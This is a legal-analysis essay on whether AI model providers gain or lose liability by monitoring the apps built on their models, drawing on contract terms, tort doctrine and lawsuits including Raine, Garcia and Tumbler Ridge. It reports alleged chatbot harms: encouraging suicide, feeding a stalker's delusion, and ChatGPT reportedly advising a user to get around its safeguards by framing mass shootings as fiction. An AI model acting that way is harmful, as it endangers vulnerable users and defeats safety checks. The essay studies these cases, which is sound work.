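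Many American courts take the three alternative grounds for this kind of liability from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law. The cyclist could argue each of them against the model provider.

The cyclist could argue that the provider's carelessness increased the danger, but this looks difficult because the app was no more dangerous with forty unopened flags than with no filter. The cyclist could argue instead that the provider took over the deployer's duty to check the app's health advice. But the provider's terms left that review with the deployer, so the provider's monitoring only supplemented the deployer's duty.

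Reliance is a more promising basis for liability. The cyclist had never heard of the app and couldn't have relied on the provider's monitoring, but under the Restatement the deployer's reliance is enough. Suppose the deployer's founder wrote in an email that the company didn't need to hire a clinician because the provider would tell them if anything was wrong. The provider's monitoring would then have made the app more dangerous by leading the deployer to forgo a better safeguard.

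A firm's duty generally extends only to what it undertook to do. A provider can therefore reduce this risk without monitoring less by telling deployers plainly that its checks are partial and that deployers must not rely on them. It takes on more risk if it advertises its monitoring as a reason to trust the apps built on its model.

### A duty to report but not to search

Under section 2258A of the US federal criminal code, an online service that gains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. The statute expressly states that it does not require services to monitor their users or search for such material, so the duty to report arises only when a service discovers it. Since 2024, the largest services have faced a fine of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure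 to report.

The Constitution helps explain the gap. If the government required companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents. Defendants could then argue that the searches violated the Fourth Amendment, which limits warrantless searches, and judges might exclude the evidence.

Like Article 7, this rule leaves services with an incentive not to search. A service must report and preserve any material it finds by searching, but if it never searches, it has neither duty until someone complains. Congress weakened this incentive with a separate provision that protects services from most lawsuits over their reports, although it doesn't pay for the search.

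### How far ignorance helps

Deliberate ignorance does not always protect a firm from liability, even where the law requires actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this wilful blindness as knowledge. Carelessness or even recklessness is not enough, because the firm must have taken a deliberate step to avoid learning the truth.

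Technical design can be such a step. The file-sharing service Aimster encrypted its users' traffic and argued that it couldn't know what they were sharing. In 2003 the Seventh Circuit rejected this defence, because a service that would otherwise be liable can't gain immunity by using encryption to avoid knowing what its users do. *Cox* has since made knowledge less important in copyright cases, but the reasoning about wilful blindness could apply in other fields. In the EU, by contrast, the recitals to the Digital Services Act state that offering encryption does not in itself amount to facilitating illegal activity, which allows for services that encrypt traffic to protect privacy.

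Constructive knowledge is easier to prove because it doesn't depend on what anyone actually suspected. Wilman notes that in Europe, a host facing a damages claim can lose its protection through "awareness", a form of constructive knowledge. In the United States, courts applying the trafficking statute or ordinary negligence consider what a reasonable company would have found out.

To prove that the model provider was wilfully blind, the cyclist's lawyer would need evidence that someone there believed the health app was probably dangerous and chose not to check. A backlog of unopened flags doesn't prove that, but a memo telling staff to leave health flags unopened might. To prove constructive knowledge, the lawyer would only have to persuade a jury that a reasonable provider would have opened the flags within three weeks. If the provider had never run a filter, there would be no flags. The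 lawyer would then have to look for warnings elsewhere, as G.G.'s lawyers did in the newspapers, and there may not be any about a six-person company that nobody has written about.

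## How closely does a model provider resemble a franchisor?

Even if a provider never ran a filter, it would still have a contract with the health app's maker, and the cyclist's lawyer could compare that contract to a franchise agreement. Under the contract, the provider, like a franchisor, sets standards, can check whether the deployer follows them, and can cut it off. But a franchisee makes the product itself under the franchisor's name, whereas the provider's own model generates the app's answers, usually without the provider's name on the app.

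| Feature | Franchisor | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Brand shown to the public | Its own, on the sign, menu and uniforms | Usually the deployer's only |
| Detailed standards | Often how to do the work | Mostly which uses are forbidden |
| Inspection | Visits, mystery shoppers, till data | Potentially every request and output, but little of the business around them |
| Power to terminate | Typically for breach | From breach only to any reason at all |
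| Revenue | A share of sales | A charge for usage |
| Number of customers | Up to tens of thousands of outlets | Hundreds of thousands of businesses or more |
| Dependence on the supplier | High | Lower where a rival's model can do the job |

Apparent agency is hard to argue when users don't know that the provider is involved. OpenAI's services agreement bars either party from using the other's name in marketing without written permission. Google (2021) bars customers of its APIs from suggesting that it sponsors or endorses them. Trademark law also limits how far a franchisor can retreat from supervision, but it doesn't limit a provider whose name isn't on the app, because the provider has no trademark there to protect.

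A large model provider has so many business customers that it has to supervise them mostly with software. The Domino's area leader in *Patterson* monitored 101 stores. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers, so at that ratio it would need about 3,000 area leaders. Software can scan every message, but it can't visit a customer's office to find out who checks the medical advice.

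A deployer can also refuse a provider's requests more easily than a franchisee can refuse a franchisor's, because it can often rewrite its software to use a rival's model, while a franchisee can't quickly change chains. A provider's hint is therefore less like an order. Easy switching also makes closing an account less effective, since a dangerous app may be running on another model the next day.

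### What three providers reserve

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's agreement and Google's API terms all reserve broad powers. Developers who use Gemini models must accept both Google's general API terms and its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) | Google (general API terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | May ask customers for information to verify how they use the service | May use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse | May monitor use, and open and use the customer's app |
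| Suspension | On a reasonable belief that a customer or its users broke the rules | If the customer breaks the agreement or policies | On a reasonable belief of a breach, without notice |
| Termination | For any reason, with 30 days' notice | For a serious breach left uncorrected for 30 days, or insolvency | For any reason, at any time |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | 6 months' fees |
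| Claims the customer must cover | Those over its inputs, or over uses that break the usage policy | Those over its applications or content, or over a breach | Those over misuse, a breach, or content sent through the API |

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such contracts, lists a newer version of OpenAI's agreement, dated January 2026, with the same 12-month cap and similar grounds for suspension.

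Some of these powers go beyond what Arby's had, since Anthropic and Google can drop a customer that has done nothing wrong. Under their terms, both also keep any right they fail to use. Courts in Oregon and Pennsylvania look at the right to control, so these clauses would help the cyclist's case there even if the provider had never invoked them. Google's terms also state that they create no agency or partnership, but courts don't treat such labels as decisive.

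A warning that deployers should not rely on the provider's checks would help the provider defend against a negligent undertaking claim, but the contracts only partly include one. Google's API terms do not disclaim a duty to monitor, and neither do Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses on use, suspension and liability. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that it has "no obligation" to review outside applications, but this clause covers only applications that connect to ChatGPT. For API customers, all three providers instead make the customer responsible for what it does with the output. Anthropic, for example, lets the customer decide where a human should review an answer. Such a clause would make it harder for the health app's founder to claim that he was counting on the provider to catch mistakes.

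A big enough customer can get different terms, but a six-person company will normally have to accept the standard form. Under the terms that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, OpenAI can't suspend a federal agency merely for breaking OpenAI's policies, and the agency doesn't have to cover claims against OpenAI. The liability cap also doesn't apply to injuries caused by OpenAI's negligence. Bargaining power only partly explains these terms, because federal law restricts open-ended promises by agencies to cover someone else's losses.

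### Lists of forbidden uses

Providers' rules are quite different from Domino's operating standards. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) counted 127 distinct restrictions across the policies of 30 developers. Anthropic had 69 of them, OpenAI had 46, and Perplexity had 12. Twenty-six of the developers prohibited misinformation or disinformation, but only eight restricted medical advice.

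Under the distinction in *Miller* between standards and methods, most of the 127 restrictions should be weak evidence of control, because a rule against a use is closer to a standard than to a method. Rules that require a professional to review health advice are an exception because they prescribe part of the method, and in the hypothetical case the lack of that review allowed the harm.

Google avoids that difficulty by prohibiting such uses. Google's 2024 terms prohibit medical advice, and according to ConductAtlas the current version, dated March 2026, still prohibits clinical uses. A ban doesn't regulate how the deployer works, so it looks less like control than a review requirement does. But it is worse for patients if deployers ignore it, because the terms then give those deployers no instructions about involving clinicians.

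Klyman argues that these policies shift responsibility from developers to users, who may be poorly equipped to take it on. He expects companies to take the rules more seriously than individuals do, because companies are more afraid of lawsuits. He found that developers who publish their models' weights list more prohibitions on average than those who keep them private (24.5 against 20), and suggests that a prohibition is easy to add if nobody can enforce it. Few developers disclosed much about enforcement. Of 14 that had supplied transparency reports, eight said whether users could appeal. The policies date from April 2024, so the counts have probably changed, but they show that a provider can forbid many uses without committing itself to check whether customers comply.

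### Who pays under the contract

In 2023 most of these contracts were harsher. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) reviewed the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is" and excluded most kinds of damages, and the institute reported that they limited the rest to $200 or whatever the customer had paid. Anthropic had the widest indemnity, under which customers promised to cover essentially any claim against it connected with their access, even if they had kept to the terms. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was arguing that European law shouldn't place all its duties on the businesses at the end of the chain, because small firms couldn't bargain for better assurances.

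Anthropic has since narrowed the indemnity it requires from customers to claims over their own inputs and uses that break its rules. OpenAI has widened its indemnity, which the institute's table lists as applying only where the user had breached the terms, to cover any third-party claim related to a customer's application under the 2025 agreement. For business customers, both companies have replaced the $200 limit with caps based on a year's fees.

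Providers have also begun to indemnify their customers. Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification* reproduces Anthropic's announcement that from January 2024 it would defend API customers against copyright claims. OpenAI offers similar protection but withdraws it if the customer disabled or ignored its safety features. Neither company's indemnity covers a customer whose app injures someone.

These clauses don't bind the cyclist, who didn't sign the contract. The cap limits what the provider owes the deployer, and the indemnity lets the provider try to recover from the deployer whatever it has to pay the cyclist. But the deployer is judgment-proof, and indemnities are generally least useful with the customers a provider most needs to monitor. To claim under Anthropic's clause, a provider might also have to prove that the deployer broke the usage policy. The forty flagged conversations would be good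 evidence of that, but they would also support the cyclist's claim.

### The provider's model writes the answer

The biggest difference between the two relationships makes the provider's position worse. The provider's computers generate every answer the app gives, including the sentence in the invented case telling the woman that she could halve her tablets, whereas McDonald's didn't cook the Big Mac that Joni Miller bit into.

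The instrumentality test has protected most franchisors, but it may protect a model provider less. If the lack of a clinician caused the harm, the deployer controlled the cause, but the provider has a much harder argument to make if the cause was the model's answer.

The lawyer may not need vicarious liability, though. The cyclist could claim that the model was defective, or that the provider trained and tested it carelessly. Those claims concern the provider's own product, so it can't avoid them by keeping fewer logs or reserving fewer powers. Staying ignorant of its customers therefore protects it from only some lawsuits.

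Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, explain why a direct claim may still fail. They treat any output as the joint result of the original model and the customer's changes, even if the only change is a written instruction. They think the developer generally shouldn't be liable for risks that come solely from how a customer applies the model, unless, for example, the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. The provider would therefore blame the instructions that the health app's maker gave the model.

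Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the base version of the model so that someone can repeat the request without the customer's changes. If the unmodified model's response to the woman includes advice to ask her doctor, the customer's instructions probably caused the original answer. The comparison requires a record of what the app sent. Unlike a franchisor worried about vicarious liability, the provider therefore has a reason to keep logs, because they might help show that it wasn't at fault.

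The earlier calculation shows how much difference a direct claim makes. Take the rule under which monitoring raised the provider's chance of having to pay from 0.1 to 0.8, and add a product claim that succeeds with probability d whether or not the provider monitors. Treat the two claims as independent. The provider's chances of paying become

q₀ = d + 0.1(1 − d) and q₁ = d + 0.8(1 − d).

With these values, monitoring cuts the provider's expected liability by $10,000 × (1.6d − 0.6). If the product claim has a one in five chance of succeeding (d = 0.2), monitoring adds $2,800 to that liability. At d = 0.375, monitoring leaves the liability unchanged, so the provider still has no reason to spend $4,000 on it. The provider will monitor only if d is above 0.625.

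In the United States, d may well be low. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025) points to the need to show what a defendant knew or intended, the difficulty of proof, and constitutional protection for speech, which might cover a model's output. Gaske (2023), in *Regulation Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*, proposes making AI providers liable for injuries that known technical advances would have prevented, if the providers could reasonably have adopted those advances. A provider couldn't defeat such a claim by saying it had never looked at its customers' conversations.

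### Google and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with its founders and Google. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company, and Google hired them back in 2024 and licensed the company's technology. Google said it had not designed or managed the app.

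In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech. The claim against Google as a component maker survived because Garcia alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in building its models into the app. A claim that Google aided and abetted also survived, based on allegations that it knew of the dangers and supplied computing services.

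In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, on terms they didn't disclose. No jury decided whether Google was liable.

The component claim shows that an upstream supplier can be sued over a product it doesn't sell to the public. But Google's alleged role was much larger than selling standard API access, and the size of that role mattered. In American law, a component maker is generally liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker takes a substantial part in fitting it into a product and this causes the product's defect. A provider whose engineers help a deployer write safer instructions is arguably taking such a part, so it has some reason not to help. If the deployer is an ordinary customer who signed up online, the claimant would have to prove that the model itself was defective. Garcia also objected to more than the wording of the answers,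 whereas the cyclist's complaint is about one piece of advice, which might count as an idea or expression under Judge Conway's distinction.

### Workday as its customers' agent

In *Mobley v. Workday* the roles are reversed, and the supplier is the agent of its customers. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through the software and got none of them.

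Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable under federal discrimination law as an agent of the employers that used its hiring software, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to it. She contrasted the software with a spreadsheet, which sorts applicants as the employer directs. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but kept the claim that the software disproportionately affected protected groups, which requires no proof of intent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period at issue. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

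Workday's possible liability comes from what its software does for employers. Mobley doesn't have to show that Workday supervised them, and Workday couldn't defeat his remaining claim by showing that it didn't know how they used the results. The ruling is a limited guide to the chatbot case because the discrimination statutes expressly extend to an employer's agents, and negligence law has no matching clause. Still, the health app's maker had arguably delegated a clinician's job to the model, and Judge Lin's reasoning suggests that a supplier may find it hard to argue that its software is merely a tool when customers let it make the decision.

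### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone further in making software companies liable for their own products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, the strict-liability law that treats AI providers as manufacturers, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software that customers use over a network. The maker of a defective component can be liable together with the maker of the finished product, so the cyclist could collect the full $3 million from the provider if a court found that a defect in the model had made the app defective. The provider can't use a contract clause to reduce what it owes the cyclist.

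It isn't clear whether bad advice counts as a defect. The directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A provider would argue that the chatbot's answer is like the column's advice. The cyclist would reply that the defect is in the software, which will keep producing such answers until somebody fixes it. The cyclist's argument seems better, but the courts will have to decide.

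Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product into circulation. The new directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, updates or a missing safety update, as long as these were within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to someone else's changes.

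This looks like the franchise problem again, because a developer that publishes its weights and can't update the copies may be safer from liability than one that keeps its model on its own computers. For a company already selling through an API, though, the rule mostly penalises neglect. The company can update its model whether or not it ever does, and it can't give up that ability without changing its whole business. Reading its logs gives it no more control, and may reveal a defect in time to fix it. Ignorance wouldn't give it a defence either, because the test under the directive is whether anyone could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

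Missing records can also hurt the provider. A court may presume that a product was defective if the defendant withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A provider that has no logs cannot be faulted for withholding them, but it has little evidence to rebut the presumption or to show that the deployer's design was to blame.

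The rule on consent is less helpful. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to another company's addition merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. But approving a particular change might count as consent. Under the 2024 Gemini terms, Google may review and approve apps with weaker safety settings, and a claimant could argue that such approval brings the change within Google's control. The directive therefore gives a provider little reason to avoid monitoring its customers, but some reason to avoid approving what they build.

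## Can a provider's own warnings be used against it in court?

People who sue AI companies have begun to cite the companies' own internal warnings. Most of these suits concern chatbots that a provider offers directly to the public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, rather than deployers' products. But they still matter to a provider deciding how closely to monitor its deployers. If OpenAI's flag on a ChatGPT account can help prove that the company should have prevented a death, a provider's flag on a deployer's health app could presumably be used the same way.

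### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI accepts the basic facts about its part, which its vice president of global policy set out in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, and the province's premier called the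 apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

The claimants and OpenAI disagree about what happened inside the company. Seven families sued in April, and thirty people who were at the school sued on 2 September. Their allegations below come from their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), and from two news reports, Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) and Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) for NPR. OpenAI's answers come from O'Leary's letter and a statement its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, gave to NPR.

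| Disputed point | Claimants' allegation | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the review found | The safety team saw a credible threat to real people and urged the company to tell the police | There was no credible and imminent planning that met the threshold for telling the police |
| Who decided | The global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety team | The head of global affairs wasn't involved, and the investigators don't report to him |
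| Why | A report would have exposed how many violent conversations ChatGPT has, and endangered a stock market listing | Politics and public relations played no part |
| The second account | OpenAI again did nothing | OpenAI didn't know about it until after the shooting |

Some of the allegations are weaker than they look. One complaint names the head of global affairs, or someone under him, as the person who decided, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they suspect but can't yet prove. The claim that reviewers wanted to call the police is better supported. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) notes that the province's complaint cites OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal.

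British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. It wants the court to make the company pay for the emergency response and the town's recovery, and change how it detects and handles threats of violence. By November there were 41 suits, all in federal court in California.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual claimants answered that nearly everyone who had helped review the account worked in California. OpenAI's monitoring therefore gave them an argument about where the cases should be heard, in addition to grounds for suing.

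On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to throw out all the suits on other grounds. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the company's two main arguments, that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. The free-speech argument fits the claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar better than the claims about OpenAI's silence, because deciding not to call the police isn't obviously speech.

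Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had apparently not ruled on dismissal by early December. On 3 December she ordered most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT made public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had wanted all of them sealed, but she allowed only narrow exceptions, chiefly for advice on making weapons and explosives. The order shows that providers who keep records also risk having a court make them public, though it doesn't decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

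If OpenAI had never run its filter, the claimants couldn't say that its staff had read the conversations and kept quiet. But they could still bring a claim over ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems, which Judge Corley described as a central issue. That claim doesn't depend on anyone at OpenAI having read the responses.

O'Leary also conceded in her letter that OpenAI would have reported the account under its new, more flexible criteria for contacting the police. The claimants will want to use this concession. Federal courts generally don't let claimants prove negligence by pointing to safety improvements that a company made after an injury, partly because companies might then hesitate to make them. But O'Leary wrote the letter only sixteen days after the shooting, and she dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before it. If the new criteria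 were in force by February, the claimants may ask why nobody applied them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. The rule also doesn't exclude the June 2025 review.

### Counting the flags

Other claimants have cited the number of times a company's filters flagged an account. Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 after his 36-year-old son, Jonathan, killed himself. He alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into a delusional romance and encouraged him to die so that the two could be together. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) notes that, according to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and Google never restricted it. Even if this is true, a flag for "sensitive content" doesn't prove that a person saw the flag or that the content showed a risk of suicide.

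Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. Their *First Amended Complaint* mainly claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, under both strict liability and negligence. The flags help mainly with the negligence claims, because they suggest that OpenAI had the means to see what was happening.

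OpenAI also used the conversations, saying in its formal answer to the suit that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. A company that deletes its logs loses evidence that could help its defense along with the evidence against it.

A provider that acts on a flag and then reverses itself may look worse than one that never acted. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a case in which a woman alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Her law firm, Edelson PC, says a human reviewer then restored the account. If that is true, OpenAI will have to explain why the reviewer thought the man was safe.

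A flag about one danger doesn't necessarily show that the company knew about another. Judge Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide while parallel state cases went ahead. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. By that reasoning, 377 flags for self-harm would be poor evidence that a company should have expected a shooting.

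The man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over this and other harms, and its attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning. It can't say quite the same about Tumbler Ridge, where it has to argue that the conversations its reviewers read didn't look like an imminent attack. The contrast is uncomfortable because a company can more easily plead ignorance about accounts its staff never opened.

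### The therapist's duty

A provider's own warning helps a claimant only if the provider had a duty to act on it. American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person, even when doing so would be easy. The main exceptions depend on a special relationship, and the best known applies to therapists.

Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he later killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

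The words "should determine" make constructive knowledge sufficient, so a therapist couldn't avoid the duty by failing to notice an obvious danger. California's legislature later narrowed liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit but don't require therapists to warn, and four that have adopted neither rule.

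Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, asked the court in October to apply the same duty to OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is a good defense against a claim under the statute, but judges created the duty before legislators put it in the statute, and judges could extend it.

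They would have to settle some details first. Poddar more or less named his target, while a ChatGPT user may talk about violence without naming anyone. It is also unclear whether a user has "communicated" a threat to OpenAI when the message reaches the model, when a filter flags it, or only when an employee reads it. If a threat counts only once an employee reads it, a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers.

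### A limited duty for AI companies

Lior, a legal scholar, thinks courts should recognise a narrow duty to protect or warn. She argues that an AI company may have specific information about a dangerous user that nobody else has, much as Poddar's doctors did, and that it has a continuing relationship with that user. The company also has less reason than a therapist to keep quiet, because *Tarasoff* forced therapists to break a professional promise of confidentiality, and users of a general-purpose chatbot have no equally strong promise.

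She proposes starting with the conversations that automated systems already flag as dangerous. Depending on the case, the company might have to restrict the account, alert the authorities or call an emergency contact the user had named. She considers Tumbler Ridge relatively straightforward because software flagged the conversations and people then read them. She also likes that a negligence claim of this kind would let courts examine what the company's staff did without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

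Lior concedes that too broad a duty could backfire, since a company might stop monitoring if ignorance freed it from the duty. She replies that courts would probably reject wilful blindness, given the clear evidence that chatbots have been involved in serious harm.

That reply works against a company that switches off its filters to avoid finding anything, but less well against one that only scales back its monitoring. A company has many ordinary reasons to adjust a filter or cut a review team, so a claimant would struggle to prove that it did so to avoid knowing. In *Raine*, for example, if OpenAI had recorded only the messages its software flagged with more than 90 per cent confidence, the family would have had 23 flags to cite instead of 377. An outsider could not easily tell whether a company had chosen that threshold to reduce false alarms or to avoid lawsuits.

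Lior's narrow duty has a similar problem. It applies to flagged conversations, so the company partly controls how often it owes the duty by deciding what to flag. Extending the duty to conversations that a reasonable company would have flagged would close that gap. But it would bring back much of the breadth that Lior wants to avoid, because courts would be deciding how thoroughly companies must search private conversations.

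OpenAI has so far responded publicly to Tumbler Ridge by promising more monitoring rather than less. O'Leary committed to better detection of banned users who return, periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems and direct contacts with Canadian police. British Columbia alleges that the company didn't follow through on promised reforms. OpenAI made these commitments under intense political pressure, which a less prominent provider might never face.

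### Should companies have to report threats?

A legislature could create a duty by statute instead of waiting for courts to develop one. The B.C. government (2026) wants national standards with clear thresholds for when AI companies must report a credible risk. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want Canada to bring consumer chatbots under planned legislation on online harms. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at these safety systems are those who make money from them.

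With a fixed threshold, a provider would at least know what to do with a flag, but choosing one is hard. Critics of mandatory reporting, including the Canadian law professor Michael Geist and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, have between them warned of missing context, false alarms, overloaded police and surveillance.

Context matters because the same words can come from a novelist, a frightened teenager or a killer. Lior notes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a moderator reading a few flagged messages knows far less about the person. Reading more of the conversation may not settle the matter. Mother Jones reported, according to The Canadian Press, that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

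Even a very good filter can flag mostly innocent people when attackers are rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everyone else would still flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the company reported every flagged user, the police would receive about 10,090 reports, and fewer than one in a hundred would identify someone planning an attack.

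Suppose that human reviewers clear 95 per cent of the innocent people and none of the attackers. The police would get about 590 reports, of which 90, or 15 per cent, would be real. Police across a large country might manage that workload. But real reviewers make mistakes in both directions. If they cleared one attacker, the victims' lawyers could show that an employee had read the conversations and done nothing, as the Tumbler Ridge claimants now say. Human review therefore protects innocent users and the police, but it also creates the most damaging evidence. A company worried about that evidence could review less, or it could report everyone its filter flags and leave the police to work out which reports are real.

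The most serious objection to a broad duty is that it could lead to surveillance. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and legal troubles. Lior warns that an overbroad duty might push companies to monitor these conversations and let governments collect and misuse them. A duty to report only what a company happens to find would be less intrusive, but it would leave companies free not to look, as the American rule on child abuse images does.

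It is also hard to know how much a report to the police would have achieved. British Columbia says the shooting wouldn't have happened if OpenAI had contacted them. To win damages, claimants will have to persuade a court that a report in June 2025 would have led the police to do something that still made a difference eight months later. The ban achieved little, since Van Rootselaar opened another account.

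### When a deployer stands in between

None of these suits involves an independent business that built its own product on a provider's model through an ordinary API account. In *Garcia*, Google allegedly did much more than sell access, and the case settled. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a North Carolina couple's claim that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plot. The school was an intermediary in that case, but it supplied only the laptop, while the finished chatbot came from Google.

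A provider has a weaker relationship with the user when there is a deployer between them. The provider's contract is with the deployer, and it may not know the user's name, age or country. If a user of someone else's tutoring app writes about attacking a school, the provider might not be able to tell the police where the school is. The deployer probably knows more, so it is usually sensible for the provider to tell the deployer first. A claimant would also find it harder to argue that the provider resembled the user's therapist, although the deployer might resemble one.

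Some providers may see only part of a warning, as OpenAI's staff would under its planned system for customers who don't let it retain their data. If a provider saw only that there was a serious alert about violence, a court would have to decide how much the provider knew.

The cyclist's case is different because the woman with epilepsy meant no harm to anyone, and no reviewer could have identified the cyclist in advance. *Tarasoff* is therefore a poor fit. The cyclist's lawyer would do better to argue that the forty flags showed the provider what the app, running on the provider's own model, was already doing.

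Most objections to reporting threats are also much weaker here. A reviewer who opens the forty conversations only has to see that the app gives advice on prescription drugs and ask the deployer which clinician checks it. She doesn't have to predict whether anyone will turn violent, call the police, or identify any users. The provider's main difficulty is that suspending the app would cut off all its users, including any who rely on it for harmless things, but the provider can question the deployer first.

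This makes a duty to act on flags easier to defend for deployers than for individual users. It also gives the cyclist's lawyer a stronger argument against a provider that left the flags unopened, which gives a cautious provider more reason to regret running the filter. Emailing the deployer would reduce the danger if the deployer then hired a clinician. If the six-person company ignored the email, the provider would have to close the account or explain to a jury why it kept selling access after putting its concerns in writing.

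## Do model providers in fact avoid looking at what business customers do?

OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API conversations for up to 30 days, and their software checks them for misuse. They look less closely at customers who ask for privacy and qualify for it.

### What providers keep and who reads it

According to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes most API conversations within 30 days but may keep them longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Like OpenAI, it also offers approved customers zero data retention, which means it doesn't store their requests or the model's answers after processing them.

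Zero-retention arrangements still allow some monitoring. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that scan conversations for signs of misuse. If OpenAI needs to investigate a severe risk, it can withdraw the arrangement from a particular customer after notifying that customer in writing. OpenAI staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

If the health app's maker had a zero-retention agreement and the provider kept only classifier results, the provider would have forty flags but no record of the flagged conversations. The cyclist's lawyer could then argue that the provider knew of a possible problem and had agreed in advance to give up the means of checking it.

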